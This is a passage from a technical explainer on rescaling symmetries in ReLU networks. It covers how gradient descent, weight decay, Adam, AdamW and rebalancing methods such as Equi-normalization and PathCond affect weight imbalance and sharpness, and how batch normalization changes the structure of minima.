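Hofmann derives the approximate rule that the final sharpness in such episodes is about as far below 2/η as the initial sharpness was above it. In the example, the minimum with the initial imbalance has a sharpness of 9.1, so the rule predicts a final sharpness of 6.9. The actual value was 6.7.

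Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied the same model using the central flow, a smooth curve that approximates the average path of gradient descent while it oscillates at the edge of stability. They found that the imbalance shrinks while the oscillation lasts and then freezes, generally before it reaches zero. For a target of 1, every stable end point satisfies

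|Q| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1).

In their three runs, the final imbalance equaled this limit, which would be 7.75 at η = 0.25. Large steps therefore rule out very unbalanced solutions without forcing the weights to balance.

A related effect occurs between parallel pathways that contribute to the same output in a linear network. With a small learning rate, one pathway takes over. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that a learning rate large enough to make this solution unstable drives the pathways back towards equal shares.

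### No fixed direction in larger networks

When a neuron has several incoming weights, finite steps can also increase its imbalance. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 1 is exactly balanced. If it is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 0.2 and 1.1, its outputs are 0.6 and 0.8, so the errors are 0.4 and −0.3. The gradient for the outgoing weight is zero because the two examples' contributions cancel. The gradient for the incoming weights is (0.2, −0.15), so one step with η = 0.1 raises the imbalance from 0 to 0.000625.

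Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found that, in ReLU networks with three hidden neurons at the edge of stability, the imbalance rose for some neurons and fell for others, as their formula predicted. The formula holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any training example during the oscillation. When they followed whole training runs, this condition failed within ten steps.

Kunin and colleagues measured the drift in a much larger network, a VGG-16 without batch normalization, which they trained on the Tiny ImageNet images for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256. They tracked the difference between the squared norms of channels in two consecutive convolutional layers. Without weight decay, their theory gives

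Q(t) = Q(0) + η ∫ (‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²) dt,

where t is the number of steps times η. The measured curves matched this formula almost perfectly, but showed no common direction of drift. The formula accounts for the drift after the fact and cannot forecast it from the starting weights, because the integral requires the gradients along the whole run.

Each step adds drift of order η², where η is the learning rate. If training runs to convergence, it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total drift is roughly proportional to η. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, long before convergence, the total is proportional to η². Medeiros found exponents between these limits, typically 1.1 to 1.6, in small networks trained on 200 artificial examples. The exponent rose with depth, from 1.07 for two layers to 1.72 for eight.

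At very small learning rates, the layer imbalances in these networks changed by less than 0.003%. At the edge of stability, they drifted 5,500 times as much as in the comparison run. Medeiros also reports that adding biases breaks the conservation law, but the law appears to break because the norms in that comparison leave out the biases.

### Noise, momentum and Adam

Training on minibatches does not by itself break the law. Rescaling leaves the loss on every batch unchanged, so each batch's gradient is perpendicular to the rescaling direction. Kunin and colleagues point out that gradient noise therefore has no component in this direction. The noise affects the imbalance only through the η² term, which depends on the squared size of the noisy gradients.

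Noise can keep this term active after training would otherwise have stopped. Hofmann adds a new random error with standard deviation σ to the target of the one-neuron network at every step. The error r then never stays at zero, even at a minimum, and the imbalance keeps shrinking. Near the balanced point, for η below 1 and small σ, it decays at an average rate of about

η²σ²/(1 − η)

per step. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, it halves about every 6,200 steps. Ordinary minibatch noise does not necessarily have this effect. If the network fits every example exactly, the gradient of every batch is zero and the imbalance stops changing.

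With momentum, each step combines the current gradient with earlier ones. Each earlier gradient was perpendicular to the rescaling direction at the weights where it was computed, but that direction has since changed slightly. Kunin and colleagues derive an equation in which the imbalance behaves like a mass on a spring with friction, driven by the gradient norms. For most standard settings, the friction dominates and momentum mainly changes how fast the imbalance evolves. They predicted oscillations at a momentum coefficient of 0.99 and observed them in VGG-16, though for a different conserved quantity, the column sums of the last layer's weights.

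Adam breaks the law more fundamentally, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In a simplified version, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradient. Starting from (3, 0.1), both weights of the one-neuron network rise by equal amounts, so training conserves w − a instead of w² − a². Training ends at about (3.21, 0.31), where the sharpness is 10.4.

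Small initial weights would still leave the layers nearly balanced in this example, but not necessarily in a wider network. Suppose all the weights of a neuron start near zero and each moves a distance d. With 512 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the squared norms become about 512d² and 10d². Small initial weights are therefore a less reliable way to balance a network trained with Adam.

### The cost of very small weights

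If all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero too. For networks without biases, this point is usually a saddle, and training that starts close to it is slow to leave. In the one-neuron network, the product p = aw obeys

dp/dt = (1 − p)(w² + a²) = (1 − p)√(Q² + 4p²)

under gradient flow. If Q and p are both close to zero, p grows at a rate of only about 2p. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), it takes a time of 2.3 to reach ½, and from (0.001, 0.001) it takes 6.9. With η = 0.1, these times correspond to about 23 and 69 steps.

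Depth makes the delay much worse. In a chain of K layers with one neuron each and all weights equal to x, the gradient has K − 1 factors of x, so

dx/dt = x^(K−1)(1 − x^K).

Starting from x = 0.001, leaving the saddle takes about 1,000 units of time with three layers and 500,000 with four, or 10,000 and 5 million steps at η = 0.1. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) shows more generally that in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the outputs by α^L and their gradients by α^(L−1).

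Vysogorets and colleagues show how to compensate for this exactly in a classifier. If one divides the outputs by α^L before the softmax and multiplies the learning rate by α², training follows the same path as in the original run, with every weight multiplied by α. But this also removes the benefit of small weights, because the ratio of incoming to outgoing norms is no closer to one than in the original run.

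The initial scale also changes how the network learns. When training starts at (3, 0.1), the incoming weight changes by less than 1%, and nearly all the learning happens in the outgoing weight. The network then behaves almost like a linear model with a fixed input feature, and the error shrinks exponentially from the start. When training starts at (0.1, 0.05), both weights grow at least tenfold.

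In a wider network, the direction of a neuron's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. The gradient for these weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, so a neuron with a large positive imbalance changes direction slowly and may keep a nearly random feature. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyzes networks that learn to imitate a single ReLU neuron, starting with neurons that are all near-duplicates of one another. In this setting, the initial imbalances can determine which neuron specializes in the target's feature.

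Changing the initial scale can therefore lead training to a different function, not just to a different point on the same orbit. If a network with smaller initial weights reaches a flatter minimum and generalizes better, its better balance may not have contributed to the improvement in generalization.

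## How weight decay and direct rebalancing pick one scaling

Without weight decay, gradient flow never changes a neuron's imbalance, so the starting weights determine which point on an orbit training reaches. In networks without normalization layers, an L2 penalty or a rebalancing algorithm can select the point instead. The penalty makes the loss lower at some points of the orbit than at others, and the algorithm rescales the neurons directly.

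### The scaling with the smallest penalty

Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights w (including its bias) and outgoing weights a. Its share of the penalty is (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖a‖²). Rescaling the neuron by c changes this to

(λ/2)(c²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/c²).

The product of the two terms in the bracket doesn't depend on c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at c² = ‖a‖/‖w‖, where the neuron is balanced and its penalty is λ‖w‖‖a‖. For example, on the hyperbola aw = 1, the penalty is about 50λ at (10, 0.1) and λ at (1, 1).

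In a deep network, each weight between two hidden layers belongs to a neuron in each layer, so balancing one neuron can unbalance another. But if we write each rescaling factor as e^z, the penalty is a convex function of the z's, like the Hessian trace earlier. If every hidden neuron lies on a path of non-zero weights from an input to an output, the penalty has exactly one minimum on the orbit, and every neuron is balanced there.

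For the one-neuron network, the penalized loss is

½(aw − 1)² + (λ/2)(w² + a²).

Its gradient is zero where (aw − 1)a = −λw and (aw − 1)w = −λa. Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by a makes their left sides equal, so w² = a². For w > 0 and λ < 1, the only solution is a = w with a² = 1 − λ. The Hessian at this point is

[[1, 1 − 2λ], [1 − 2λ, 1]],

with eigenvalues 2 − 2λ and 2λ. The formerly flat direction now has curvature 2λ, and the minimum is isolated. With λ = 0.0005, the weights are both about 0.99975 and the eigenvalues are 1.999 and 0.001.

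The penalty also changes the function, since the network outputs 1 − λ instead of 1 on the training example. If λ is 1 or more, the best weights are zero.

In any ReLU network, at a penalized minimum away from kinks, every non-zero rescaling direction has curvature exactly 2λ, as long as the penalty includes the biases. The penalty adds λ to each eigenvalue, and the data loss L contributes the other λ because its gradient at this minimum is −λθ rather than zero. Substituting ∇L = −λθ into the earlier identity Hv + D∇L = 0, where H is the Hessian of L and v = Dθ is a neuron's rescaling direction, gives Hv = λDθ = λv.

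### How long balancing takes

Under gradient flow, the penalty adds −λw to the rate of change of w and −λa to that of a. The data loss still has no effect on the imbalance Q = ‖w‖² − ‖a‖², so

dQ/dt = −2λ‖w‖² + 2λ‖a‖² = −2λQ,

and therefore Q(t) = Q(0)e^(−2λt).

One gradient descent step with learning rate η corresponds to a time of η. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step lowers Q by about 0.01%, so Q takes about 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. Training from (3, 0.1) with these settings fits the data within a few steps and then moves slowly along the hyperbola of minima towards its balanced point. The table gives the sharpness of the loss without the penalty.

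| Steps | Imbalance | (w, a) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few | 8.95 | (3.01, 0.33) | 9.17 |
| 10,000 | 3.29 | (1.89, 0.53) | 3.85 |
| 20,000 | 1.21 | (1.33, 0.75) | 2.34 |
| 40,000 | 0.16 | (1.04, 0.96) | 2.01 |

Whether a training run is long enough for weight decay to remove most of the imbalance depends on its settings. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, or about 11,700 steps, with λ = 0.001 and no momentum. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the highest they tried, the imbalance would fall to about a tenth of its starting value. At 0.001, it would fall by only 2%. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for about 457,000 steps, with batches of 256, λ = 0.0001 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Momentum made each step about ten times as effective, so the imbalance would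 at first fall by a factor of e about once per epoch, and little of it would remain after the first few epochs.

Finite steps can also create new imbalance. With the penalty, the earlier formula for one step becomes

Q_new = (1 − ηλ)²Q + η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²).

where the gradients are those of the data loss alone. If noise keeps the average difference between their squared norms at some value Δ, the imbalance settles around ηΔ/(2λ) instead of zero. With the settings above and Δ = 0.01, that is about 1.

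### Minima that stay connected

An L2 penalty can leave some eigenvalues of the Hessian at zero, even though it adds λ to each one. The penalized minimum is not a minimum of the data loss, so the data loss can have negative curvature there, and the penalty exactly cancels a curvature of −λ.

To see this happen, split a neuron with weights (w, a) into two neurons with weights

(√p·w, √p·a) and (√(1−p)·w, √(1−p)·a),

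where p is between 0 and 1. By positive homogeneity, the first contributes p times the original neuron's output and the second contributes 1 − p times. The squared weights divide in the same proportions. The function and the penalty are therefore the same for every p.

Applied to the one-neuron minimum, this gives a curve of global minima for a network with two hidden neurons:

w₁ = a₁ = √(p(1−λ)), w₂ = a₂ = √((1−p)(1−λ)).

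All of these points are balanced, so rescaling does not connect them. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of the penalized Hessian are 2 − 2λ, 2λ, 2λ and 0. The two eigenvalues of 2λ belong to the rescaling directions, and the zero belongs to the direction in which p changes. In that direction, the data loss alone has curvature −λ. More training data would not remove the zero eigenvalue, because the network computes the same function along the whole curve.

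The same construction works in any layer of a deeper network. If a penalized minimum has an active neuron and, in the same layer, a neuron whose weights are all zero, moving a little of the first neuron's weight to the second leaves the loss unchanged. Nearby points on this path are also minima, so the original minimum is not isolated. The same is true if one neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's in the same layer. An L2 penalty removes the continuous sets of minima that come from rescaling, but networks with spare neurons still have others.

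### Fewer distinct neurons

Rescaling does not change the product ‖w‖‖a‖, which we call the strength of a neuron. At a penalized minimum every neuron is balanced, so the total penalty of a network with one hidden layer is λ times the sum of the strengths. *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) replaces squares with products in the same way for networks with batch normalization, where a trainable scale and shift take the place of the incoming weights.

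Unlike a sum of squares, a sum of strengths is the same kind of penalty as in the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero unless increasing its strength would lower the data loss by more than λ per unit. In the one-neuron network, the data loss initially falls by 1 per unit of strength, so the neuron's weights become zero when λ reaches 1.

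This also changes which functions are minima. Suppose a network has two inputs and must output 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two functions that fit are

max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0).

The first needs one neuron with strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The second needs two neurons with strength 1 each, for a total of 2. Both functions have zero loss without a penalty, but adding a small one puts the minimum close to the first function. The choice affects predictions on new inputs. For example, at (1, −1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

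For one output and m training examples, there is always a penalized global minimum with at most m active neurons. To prove this, suppose a minimum has more. Each neuron's outputs on the m examples form a vector with m entries, and more than m such vectors are linearly dependent. We can therefore adjust the strengths without changing any output on the training data. The sum of the strengths must stay constant, because otherwise the adjustment or its reverse would lower the penalty. Some strengths therefore rise while others fall, and we can continue until one reaches zero. We repeat this until at most m active neurons are left.

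So if the hidden layer has more than m neurons, no global minimum is isolated, except possibly the one where all the weights are zero. If all the neurons are active, we can shift their strengths as in the proof. If some are zero, we can split an active one.

However, the penalty limits only the number of distinct neurons. Splitting one neuron into a hundred copies does not change the penalty, so a network trained with weight decay can have many active neurons that together compute a function that a few could compute.

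In deeper networks, an L2 penalty can also shut down the whole network. In a chain of three layers with one neuron each and all weights equal to x, gradient flow on the penalized loss gives

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³) − λx.

Near zero, the weights grow only if x is larger than about λ. Starting from x = 0.001, they grow if λ is 0.0005 but shrink to zero if λ is 0.002. Very small initial weights help with balance, but weight decay can therefore stop them from growing.

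### Decoupled decay in AdamW

For plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is the same as shrinking every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step. For Adam it is not, because Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for training large language models, keeps the shrinking separate:

θ ← (1 − ηω)θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Here m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the data-loss gradient and its square, ω is the decay strength, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is called decoupled weight decay.

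If we ignore ε, AdamW's step is −η(m̂ + ω√v̂·θ)/√v̂. Decoupled decay therefore acts like a penalty with a separate coefficient, ω√v̂, for each weight, and these coefficients change during training. AdamW does not minimize a fixed loss L + (λ/2)‖θ‖², so the proof that minima are balanced does not apply.

In the simplified version of Adam in which all weights take steps of equal size, the gradient steps leave w − a unchanged in the one-neuron example, and the decay multiplies it by 1 − ηω per step, so the weights still end up balanced. The weights of a wider neuron may not. If they are all positive and their gradients always have the same sign, they approach the same size, so a neuron with 512 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, as in the earlier example, ends up unbalanced.

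Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that AdamW keeps two rescaled copies of a network equivalent only if each weight that is s times as large in one copy also has a learning rate s times as large there, with ω and ε divided by s. With shared settings, the copies generally drift apart. Kim extends this result to the other standard optimizers, including gradient descent with momentum. These optimizers compute each weight matrix's update from that matrix's own gradients. When the matrix is scaled up, its gradients shrink, but its update would have to grow to keep the copies equivalent. Path-SGD avoids this problem because its step sizes also depend on the other weights along each path.

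### Equi-normalization

Instead of waiting for weight decay to balance the neurons, Stock and colleagues move the network directly to the smallest-norm point on its orbit. Their algorithm, Equi-normalization, goes through the hidden layers in order. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by

√(‖outgoing weights‖ / ‖incoming weights‖)

and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, which makes the two norms equal. It rescales the biases to match but leaves them out of the norms. Balancing one layer disturbs the layer before it, so the algorithm repeats the whole cycle.

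The chain with weights 1, 2 and 4 has a sharpness of 84. Balancing the first neuron gives (1.41, 1.41, 4), and balancing the second gives (1.41, 2.38, 2.38). After another cycle, the weights are (1.83, 2.09, 2.09), and they approach (2, 2, 2), where the sharpness is 48. Stock and colleagues prove that if every hidden neuron is connected to an input and an output, the algorithm always converges to the unique rescaling with the smallest norm. Measuring sharpness at this point is therefore another way to assign one value to each orbit.

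In training, they ran one cycle after every SGD step and rescaled the momentum to match. For ResNet-18, a cycle processes about 12 million numbers, compared with 636 million for batch normalization with batches of 256. The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet. For stability, the networks in the first two columns had a single batch normalization layer at the end.

| Batch size | Baseline | Equi-normalization | Batch normalization throughout |
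|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 66.2% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| 64 | 68.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| 128 | 69.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| 256 | 69.6% | 71.1% | 71.4% |

Rebalancing improved on the baseline by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Imbalance in the initial weights can hardly explain the whole gain at batch size 256, since weight decay alone would have removed most of that imbalance within a few epochs. Rebalancing may have helped early in training or removed imbalance that gradient noise kept creating.

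On CIFAR-10, Equi-normalization alone raised a convolutional network's accuracy only from 88.9% to 89.3%, while batch normalization alone reached 90.3% and the two together reached 91.4%. Stock and colleagues also gave the norms of earlier layers more weight when they used Equi-normalization alone, so they were not aiming for exact balance.

The method gave poor results on the deeper ResNet-50. The method needs skip connections with trainable weights, which made the network harder to train without batch normalization. Stock and colleagues doubt that the smallest norm is the best criterion for training.

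### Moving to the largest gradient

Symmetry teleportation has almost the opposite aim. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) pause training a few times to move the weights to a point with the same loss but a larger gradient, so that the next steps lower the loss faster.

In the one-neuron network, the squared norm of the gradient is (aw − 1)²(w² + a²). On an orbit, this norm is smallest at the balanced point and grows without limit away from it, so no point on the orbit maximizes it. The teleportation experiments avoid this problem by taking only a few steps of gradient ascent. *Level Set Teleportation* (Mishkin, Bietti and Gower, 2024) notes that the maximization may have no solution for ReLU networks in general, and that adding weight decay fixes this because it keeps the set of weights with a given loss bounded.

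On MNIST, teleportation lowered the training loss of a leaky ReLU network faster, but the network overfitted earlier and its validation accuracy was slightly worse. Mishkin and colleagues tested a more general version, which can move to any weights with the same or a lower loss, on 120 small classification problems with ReLU networks. This version helped every optimizer they tried, though they did not count the time needed to find the new weights. The advantage shrank as they weakened the weight decay.

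*Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) proves that teleportation can make gradient descent converge faster, partly at the quadratic rate typical of Newton's method. Mishkin and colleagues note that the proof requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, but the loss of a ReLU network is not strongly convex.

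Both balancing and unbalancing a network can speed up training. In the one-neuron example, the better choice depends on the learning rate. Near a minimum of the loss, each gradient descent step multiplies the error aw − 1 by about 1 − η(w² + a²). Rescaling the weights changes w² + a², so it affects this factor in the same way as changing η. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.8 at the balanced point (1, 1), nearly 0 at (3.15, 0.32) and −9 at (10, 0.1), so some imbalance helps but too much makes training diverge. With η = 0.5, the factor is 0 at (1, 1).

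### PathCond

Lebeurrier and colleagues show that for a network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, the rescaling with the smallest weight norm also has the smallest gradient and, for squared loss, the smallest sharpness. In larger networks, different rescalings can minimize these quantities, so one has to choose a criterion. Their method, PathCond, uses the path products.

Under gradient flow, the vector Φ of all path products changes according to

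dΦ/dt = −P∇ℓ(Φ),

where ℓ is the loss written as a function of the path products, and P is a matrix that depends on the weights. Rescaling leaves Φ and ∇ℓ unchanged but alters P. If P were the identity matrix, the path products themselves would follow gradient flow. PathCond therefore looks for the rescaling that brings P as close as possible to a multiple of the identity. It measures closeness by the log-determinant divergence, which compares the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues with the sum of their logarithms.

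P has a row for every path, far too many to compute. But a much smaller matrix, with one row per weight, has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the practical version of the method uses only its diagonal. The diagonal entries are the numbers γ by which Path-SGD divides its gradients. In terms of these, PathCond minimizes

p log(Σγᵢ) − Σ log γᵢ,

where p is the number of weights and biases. This expression is smallest when the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the γ's to their geometric mean is smallest, so the method makes the γ's as equal as rescaling allows. At (10, 0.1), they are 0.01 and 100, and the ratio is about 50. At (1, 1), both are 1 and so is the ratio.

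The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute all the γ's with a single backward pass.
2. Go through the hidden neurons one at a time and set each neuron's factor to its best value given the others, which is a matter of solving a quadratic equation. Repeat this ten times.
3. Rescale the network once, before training starts.

This problem is also convex in the logarithms of the factors, but ten passes are not always enough to converge. For ResNet-18 and a convolutional network, ten passes achieved only 20% to 30% of the possible improvement in the criterion. The whole procedure took 22% to 103% as long as one training epoch.

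Lebeurrier and colleagues first tested PathCond on fully connected networks with 2 to 8 hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001. The rescaled networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs than networks without rescaling. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. Equi-normalization gave no improvement.

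These networks had batch normalization after every hidden layer, which cancels the factor on a neuron's incoming weights but not the one on its outgoing weights. If the batch normalization parameters stay fixed, as Lebeurrier and colleagues describe, the rescaled network generally starts from a different function, so the speed-up may not come from the scaling alone.

A second experiment avoided this problem, because its convolutional network had batch normalization only after the last layer. With PathCond, the network came close to its final training accuracy about 20 epochs earlier than the baseline did, and its best test accuracy was 80% instead of 77%. But the learning rate was again only 0.001. Stock and colleagues trained the same architecture with momentum and learning rates chosen from 0.01 to 0.1, and their baseline without rescaling reached 88.9%. Lebeurrier and colleagues also found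 that the benefit of PathCond faded as they raised the learning rate. PathCond may therefore help partly by compensating for a learning rate that is too low, as imbalance can in the one-neuron example.

PathCond rescales the weights most when layer widths differ a lot or the initial weights are very small. If all layers have the same large width n and the initial weights have variance 1/n, the γ's are nearly equal from the start, and PathCond changes almost nothing. In tests on autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it, PathCond had more effect when that layer was narrower.

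### When the scaling matters

Large imbalances can harm training, but ordinary training may not produce imbalances large enough for rebalancing to help. Kim tested this on transformers by rescaling pairs of weight matrices, such as the query and key matrices of an attention layer. This rescaling doesn't change the function each model computes, even though the models contain normalization layers.

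The main experiment used a language model with 24 layers and 101 million parameters, trained with AdamW for 30,000 steps. In some runs, Kim first multiplied each query matrix by a factor that grew with depth, up to about 100 in the last layer, and divided the key matrix by the same factor. In some of the runs, Kim also rebalanced all query-key pairs every 100 steps by giving the two matrices equal norms. The table shows the average perplexity over seven pairs of runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

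| Start | No rebalancing | Rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.88 | 22.91 |
| Unbalanced on purpose | 23.28 | 22.90 |

Rebalancing removed the damage from the unbalanced start but did not improve training from the ordinary start. Without rebalancing, the final query and key norms differed by a factor of about 20 after the unbalanced start and by only about 16% after the ordinary one. AdamW's weight decay did not repair the large imbalance in 30,000 steps.

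The damage was greater in other settings. Kim took partly trained models with 124 million parameters, rescaled all the suitable pairs, and continued training with a fresh optimizer. The rescaling hardly changed the loss at first, but after 5,000 more steps the perplexity was 24.6 instead of 20.8. Rebalancing brought it to within 0.02 of the original. With Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update, an unbalanced start raised the final perplexity from 24 to 58, and rebalancing brought it back to 24.

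Some imbalance also arises without deliberate rescaling. Kim found that in Pythia 410M, a public language model, the query and key norms drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers. Rescaling had a far larger effect in the last layer of the deliberately unbalanced models, where it changed the ratio of the two norms by a factor of about 10,000.

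## What batch normalization removes and what it leaves

Weight decay and rebalancing pick one scaling from the many that compute the same function. Normalization layers instead stop the size of certain weights from affecting the network's output. In BatchNorm, these are the incoming weights of each neuron. The minima still form continuous sets, with more flat directions than without normalization.

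### The computation

BatchNorm usually sits between a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU, and during training it processes a whole batch of examples together. Let z₁, …, z_B be one neuron's sums on the B examples in a batch. As Ioffe and Szegedy defined it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), the method has three steps:

1. Compute the mean μ of the sums and their variance σ², which is the average of (zᵢ − μ)².
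2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε). The small constant ε prevents division by zero.
3. Multiply by a gain γ and add a shift β, which gives yᵢ = γẑᵢ + β. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights.

The ReLU then acts on yᵢ. In a convolutional network, the mean and variance are computed over all positions in a channel and all examples in the batch, and each channel has one γ and one β.

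A neuron has a single input with weight w = 1, and a batch contains the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The weighted sums are also 1, 2 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.816, so the normalized sums are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If w = 2, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.633, and the normalized sums are the same as before. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the neuron outputs 0, 1 and 3.45 in both cases.

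Doubling the weight doubles both zᵢ − μ and σ, so their ratio doesn't change. If we ignore ε, this holds for any positive factor and any number of incoming weights scaled together. Subtracting the mean removes any bias added before BatchNorm, so designers usually leave that bias out and rely on β.

BatchNorm does not restrict what the neuron can compute. Setting γ = σ and β = μ brings back the original sums.

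After training, the network has to handle one example at a time, so it uses fixed values of μ and σ from the training data. BatchNorm is then a multiplication and an addition, which one can combine with the neuron's own weights and bias to get an ordinary ReLU neuron with incoming weights γw/σ and bias β − γμ/σ, or 2.45 and −3.90 in the example. Doubling w now changes the output, unless one also recomputes μ and σ.

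### Signals that keep their size

Without normalization, the effects of badly scaled layers compound. If each of 50 layers multiplies the typical size of the signal by 1.5, the signal grows by a factor of about 600 million, and if each layer halves it, the signal shrinks to almost nothing. BatchNorm prevents both by dividing out the scale of the weights at every layer. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, point out that during training a normalized sum in a batch of B examples cannot exceed √(B − 1), whatever the weights, which is 1.41 for a batch of three.

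The scale of a layer's weights also has no effect on the gradient the layer passes back to earlier layers. Ioffe and Szegedy expected this to allow higher learning rates, and tested it by training Inception, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The original network took 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding BatchNorm alone reduced this to 13.3 million. Using a learning rate five times as high reduced it to 2.1 million, but that version also included several other changes, such as weaker weight decay, so the further reduction doesn't isolate the effect of BatchNorm. At the same higher learning rate, the original network's weights overflowed.

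Ioffe and Szegedy also conjectured that BatchNorm would help gradients keep their size as they pass through many layers. But *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) finds that, in fully connected networks with random weights, BatchNorm strongly limits how deep the network can be and still train. Removing the effect of the weights' scale is therefore not enough to make every deep network trainable.

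### From hyperbolas to rays

In a plain ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights w by c > 0 leaves the function unchanged only if we divide the outgoing weights by c. With BatchNorm, the function stays the same even if we don't change the outgoing weights, so it is invariant to the scale of w. If a minimum has incoming weights w, replacing them with cw gives another minimum for every c > 0. These minima form a ray from the origin, excluding the origin itself, so none of them is isolated.

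The one-neuron network is too small to illustrate this fully, because only the sign of its single incoming weight matters. Take a neuron with two incoming weights and the four training inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the target is the first coordinate. The neuron's sums then have mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖. Fix γ = 1, β = 2, the outgoing weight at 1 and the output bias at −2. This keeps the neuron active on all four inputs, and the loss is

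L(w) = 1 − w₁/‖w‖.

This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w and the first axis, so it depends only on the direction of w. The minima are the points (r, 0) with r > 0.

The gradient and Hessian do depend on the length of w. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) once and then twice with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w) and c²H(cw) = H(w), so

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c².

Along each ray, the gradient is therefore proportional to 1/‖w‖ and the Hessian to 1/‖w‖². In the example, the gradient is (−0.354, 0.354) at w = (1, 1) and (−0.177, 0.177) at w = (2, 2). At the minimum (r, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 1/r².

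Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives ∇L · w = 0, and differentiating this with respect to w gives

Hw + ∇L = 0.

Kunin and colleagues derive both identities from the same rule as those for ordinary rescaling. At a minimum, Hw = 0, so the Hessian is still singular, with w as a null vector. Because a ray is straight, moving along w leaves the loss exactly constant, whereas moving along the tangent to the hyperbola raised it by ½t⁴.

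Away from a minimum, the Hessian H can be invertible here too. At w = (1, 1), for example, its determinant is −0.125. The loss has no curvature along the ray through w, but the gradient shrinks as w grows along that ray, so Hw is not zero.

These results require a gradient that accounts for how μ and σ depend on the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy describe what can happen otherwise when a neuron has a bias before normalization and each training step ignores the bias's effect on the mean. The step changes the bias to lower the loss, but subtracting the new mean cancels the change. The next step repeats the change, so the bias keeps growing while the loss stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derives the 1/‖w‖ law while treating μ and σ as constants. This gives the right power of ‖w‖, but the resulting gradient is generally not perpendicular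 to w.

### The rescaling that survives

The original rescaling symmetry remains, but it now acts on the gain γ and shift β. Multiplying both by c > 0 multiplies yᵢ and the ReLU's output by c, and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by c restores the function. For the batch 1, 2, 3, changing γ from 2 to 20 and β from 1 to 10 changes the neuron's outputs from 0, 1 and 3.45 to 0, 10 and 34.5, and changing the outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1 cancels the difference. Once BatchNorm is absorbed into the neuron after training, this is ordinary rescaling, because it multiplies both the incoming weights γw/σ and the bias β − γμ/σ by c.

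To see the resulting minima, put BatchNorm into the one-neuron network, hold β at 0, and train on x = 1 and x = 3 with targets 0 and 1. For every w > 0, the normalized sums are −1 and 1. If γ is positive, the neuron outputs 0 and γ, and the loss is

¼(aγ − 1)².

The minima satisfy aγ = 1, which is the old hyperbola with γ in place of w. The incoming weight w can be any positive number, so the minima now form a surface in (w, γ, a) space instead of a curve.

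In a larger network, each hidden neuron has two such directions. One consists of its incoming weights, and the other consists of γ, β and the outgoing weights with their signs reversed. At a minimum away from kinks, the Hessian of a network with N hidden neurons and BatchNorm before every ReLU has at least 2N zero eigenvalues, compared with at least N without BatchNorm. This count assumes that every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and that its γ and β are not both zero. The directions are then independent, because only a neuron's second direction involves its γ and β, and no two neurons share incoming weights. *Understanding symmetries in deep networks* (Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla, 2015) points out that networks with BatchNorm have more complex scaling symmetries, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the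 enlarged set of symmetries for ReLU networks.

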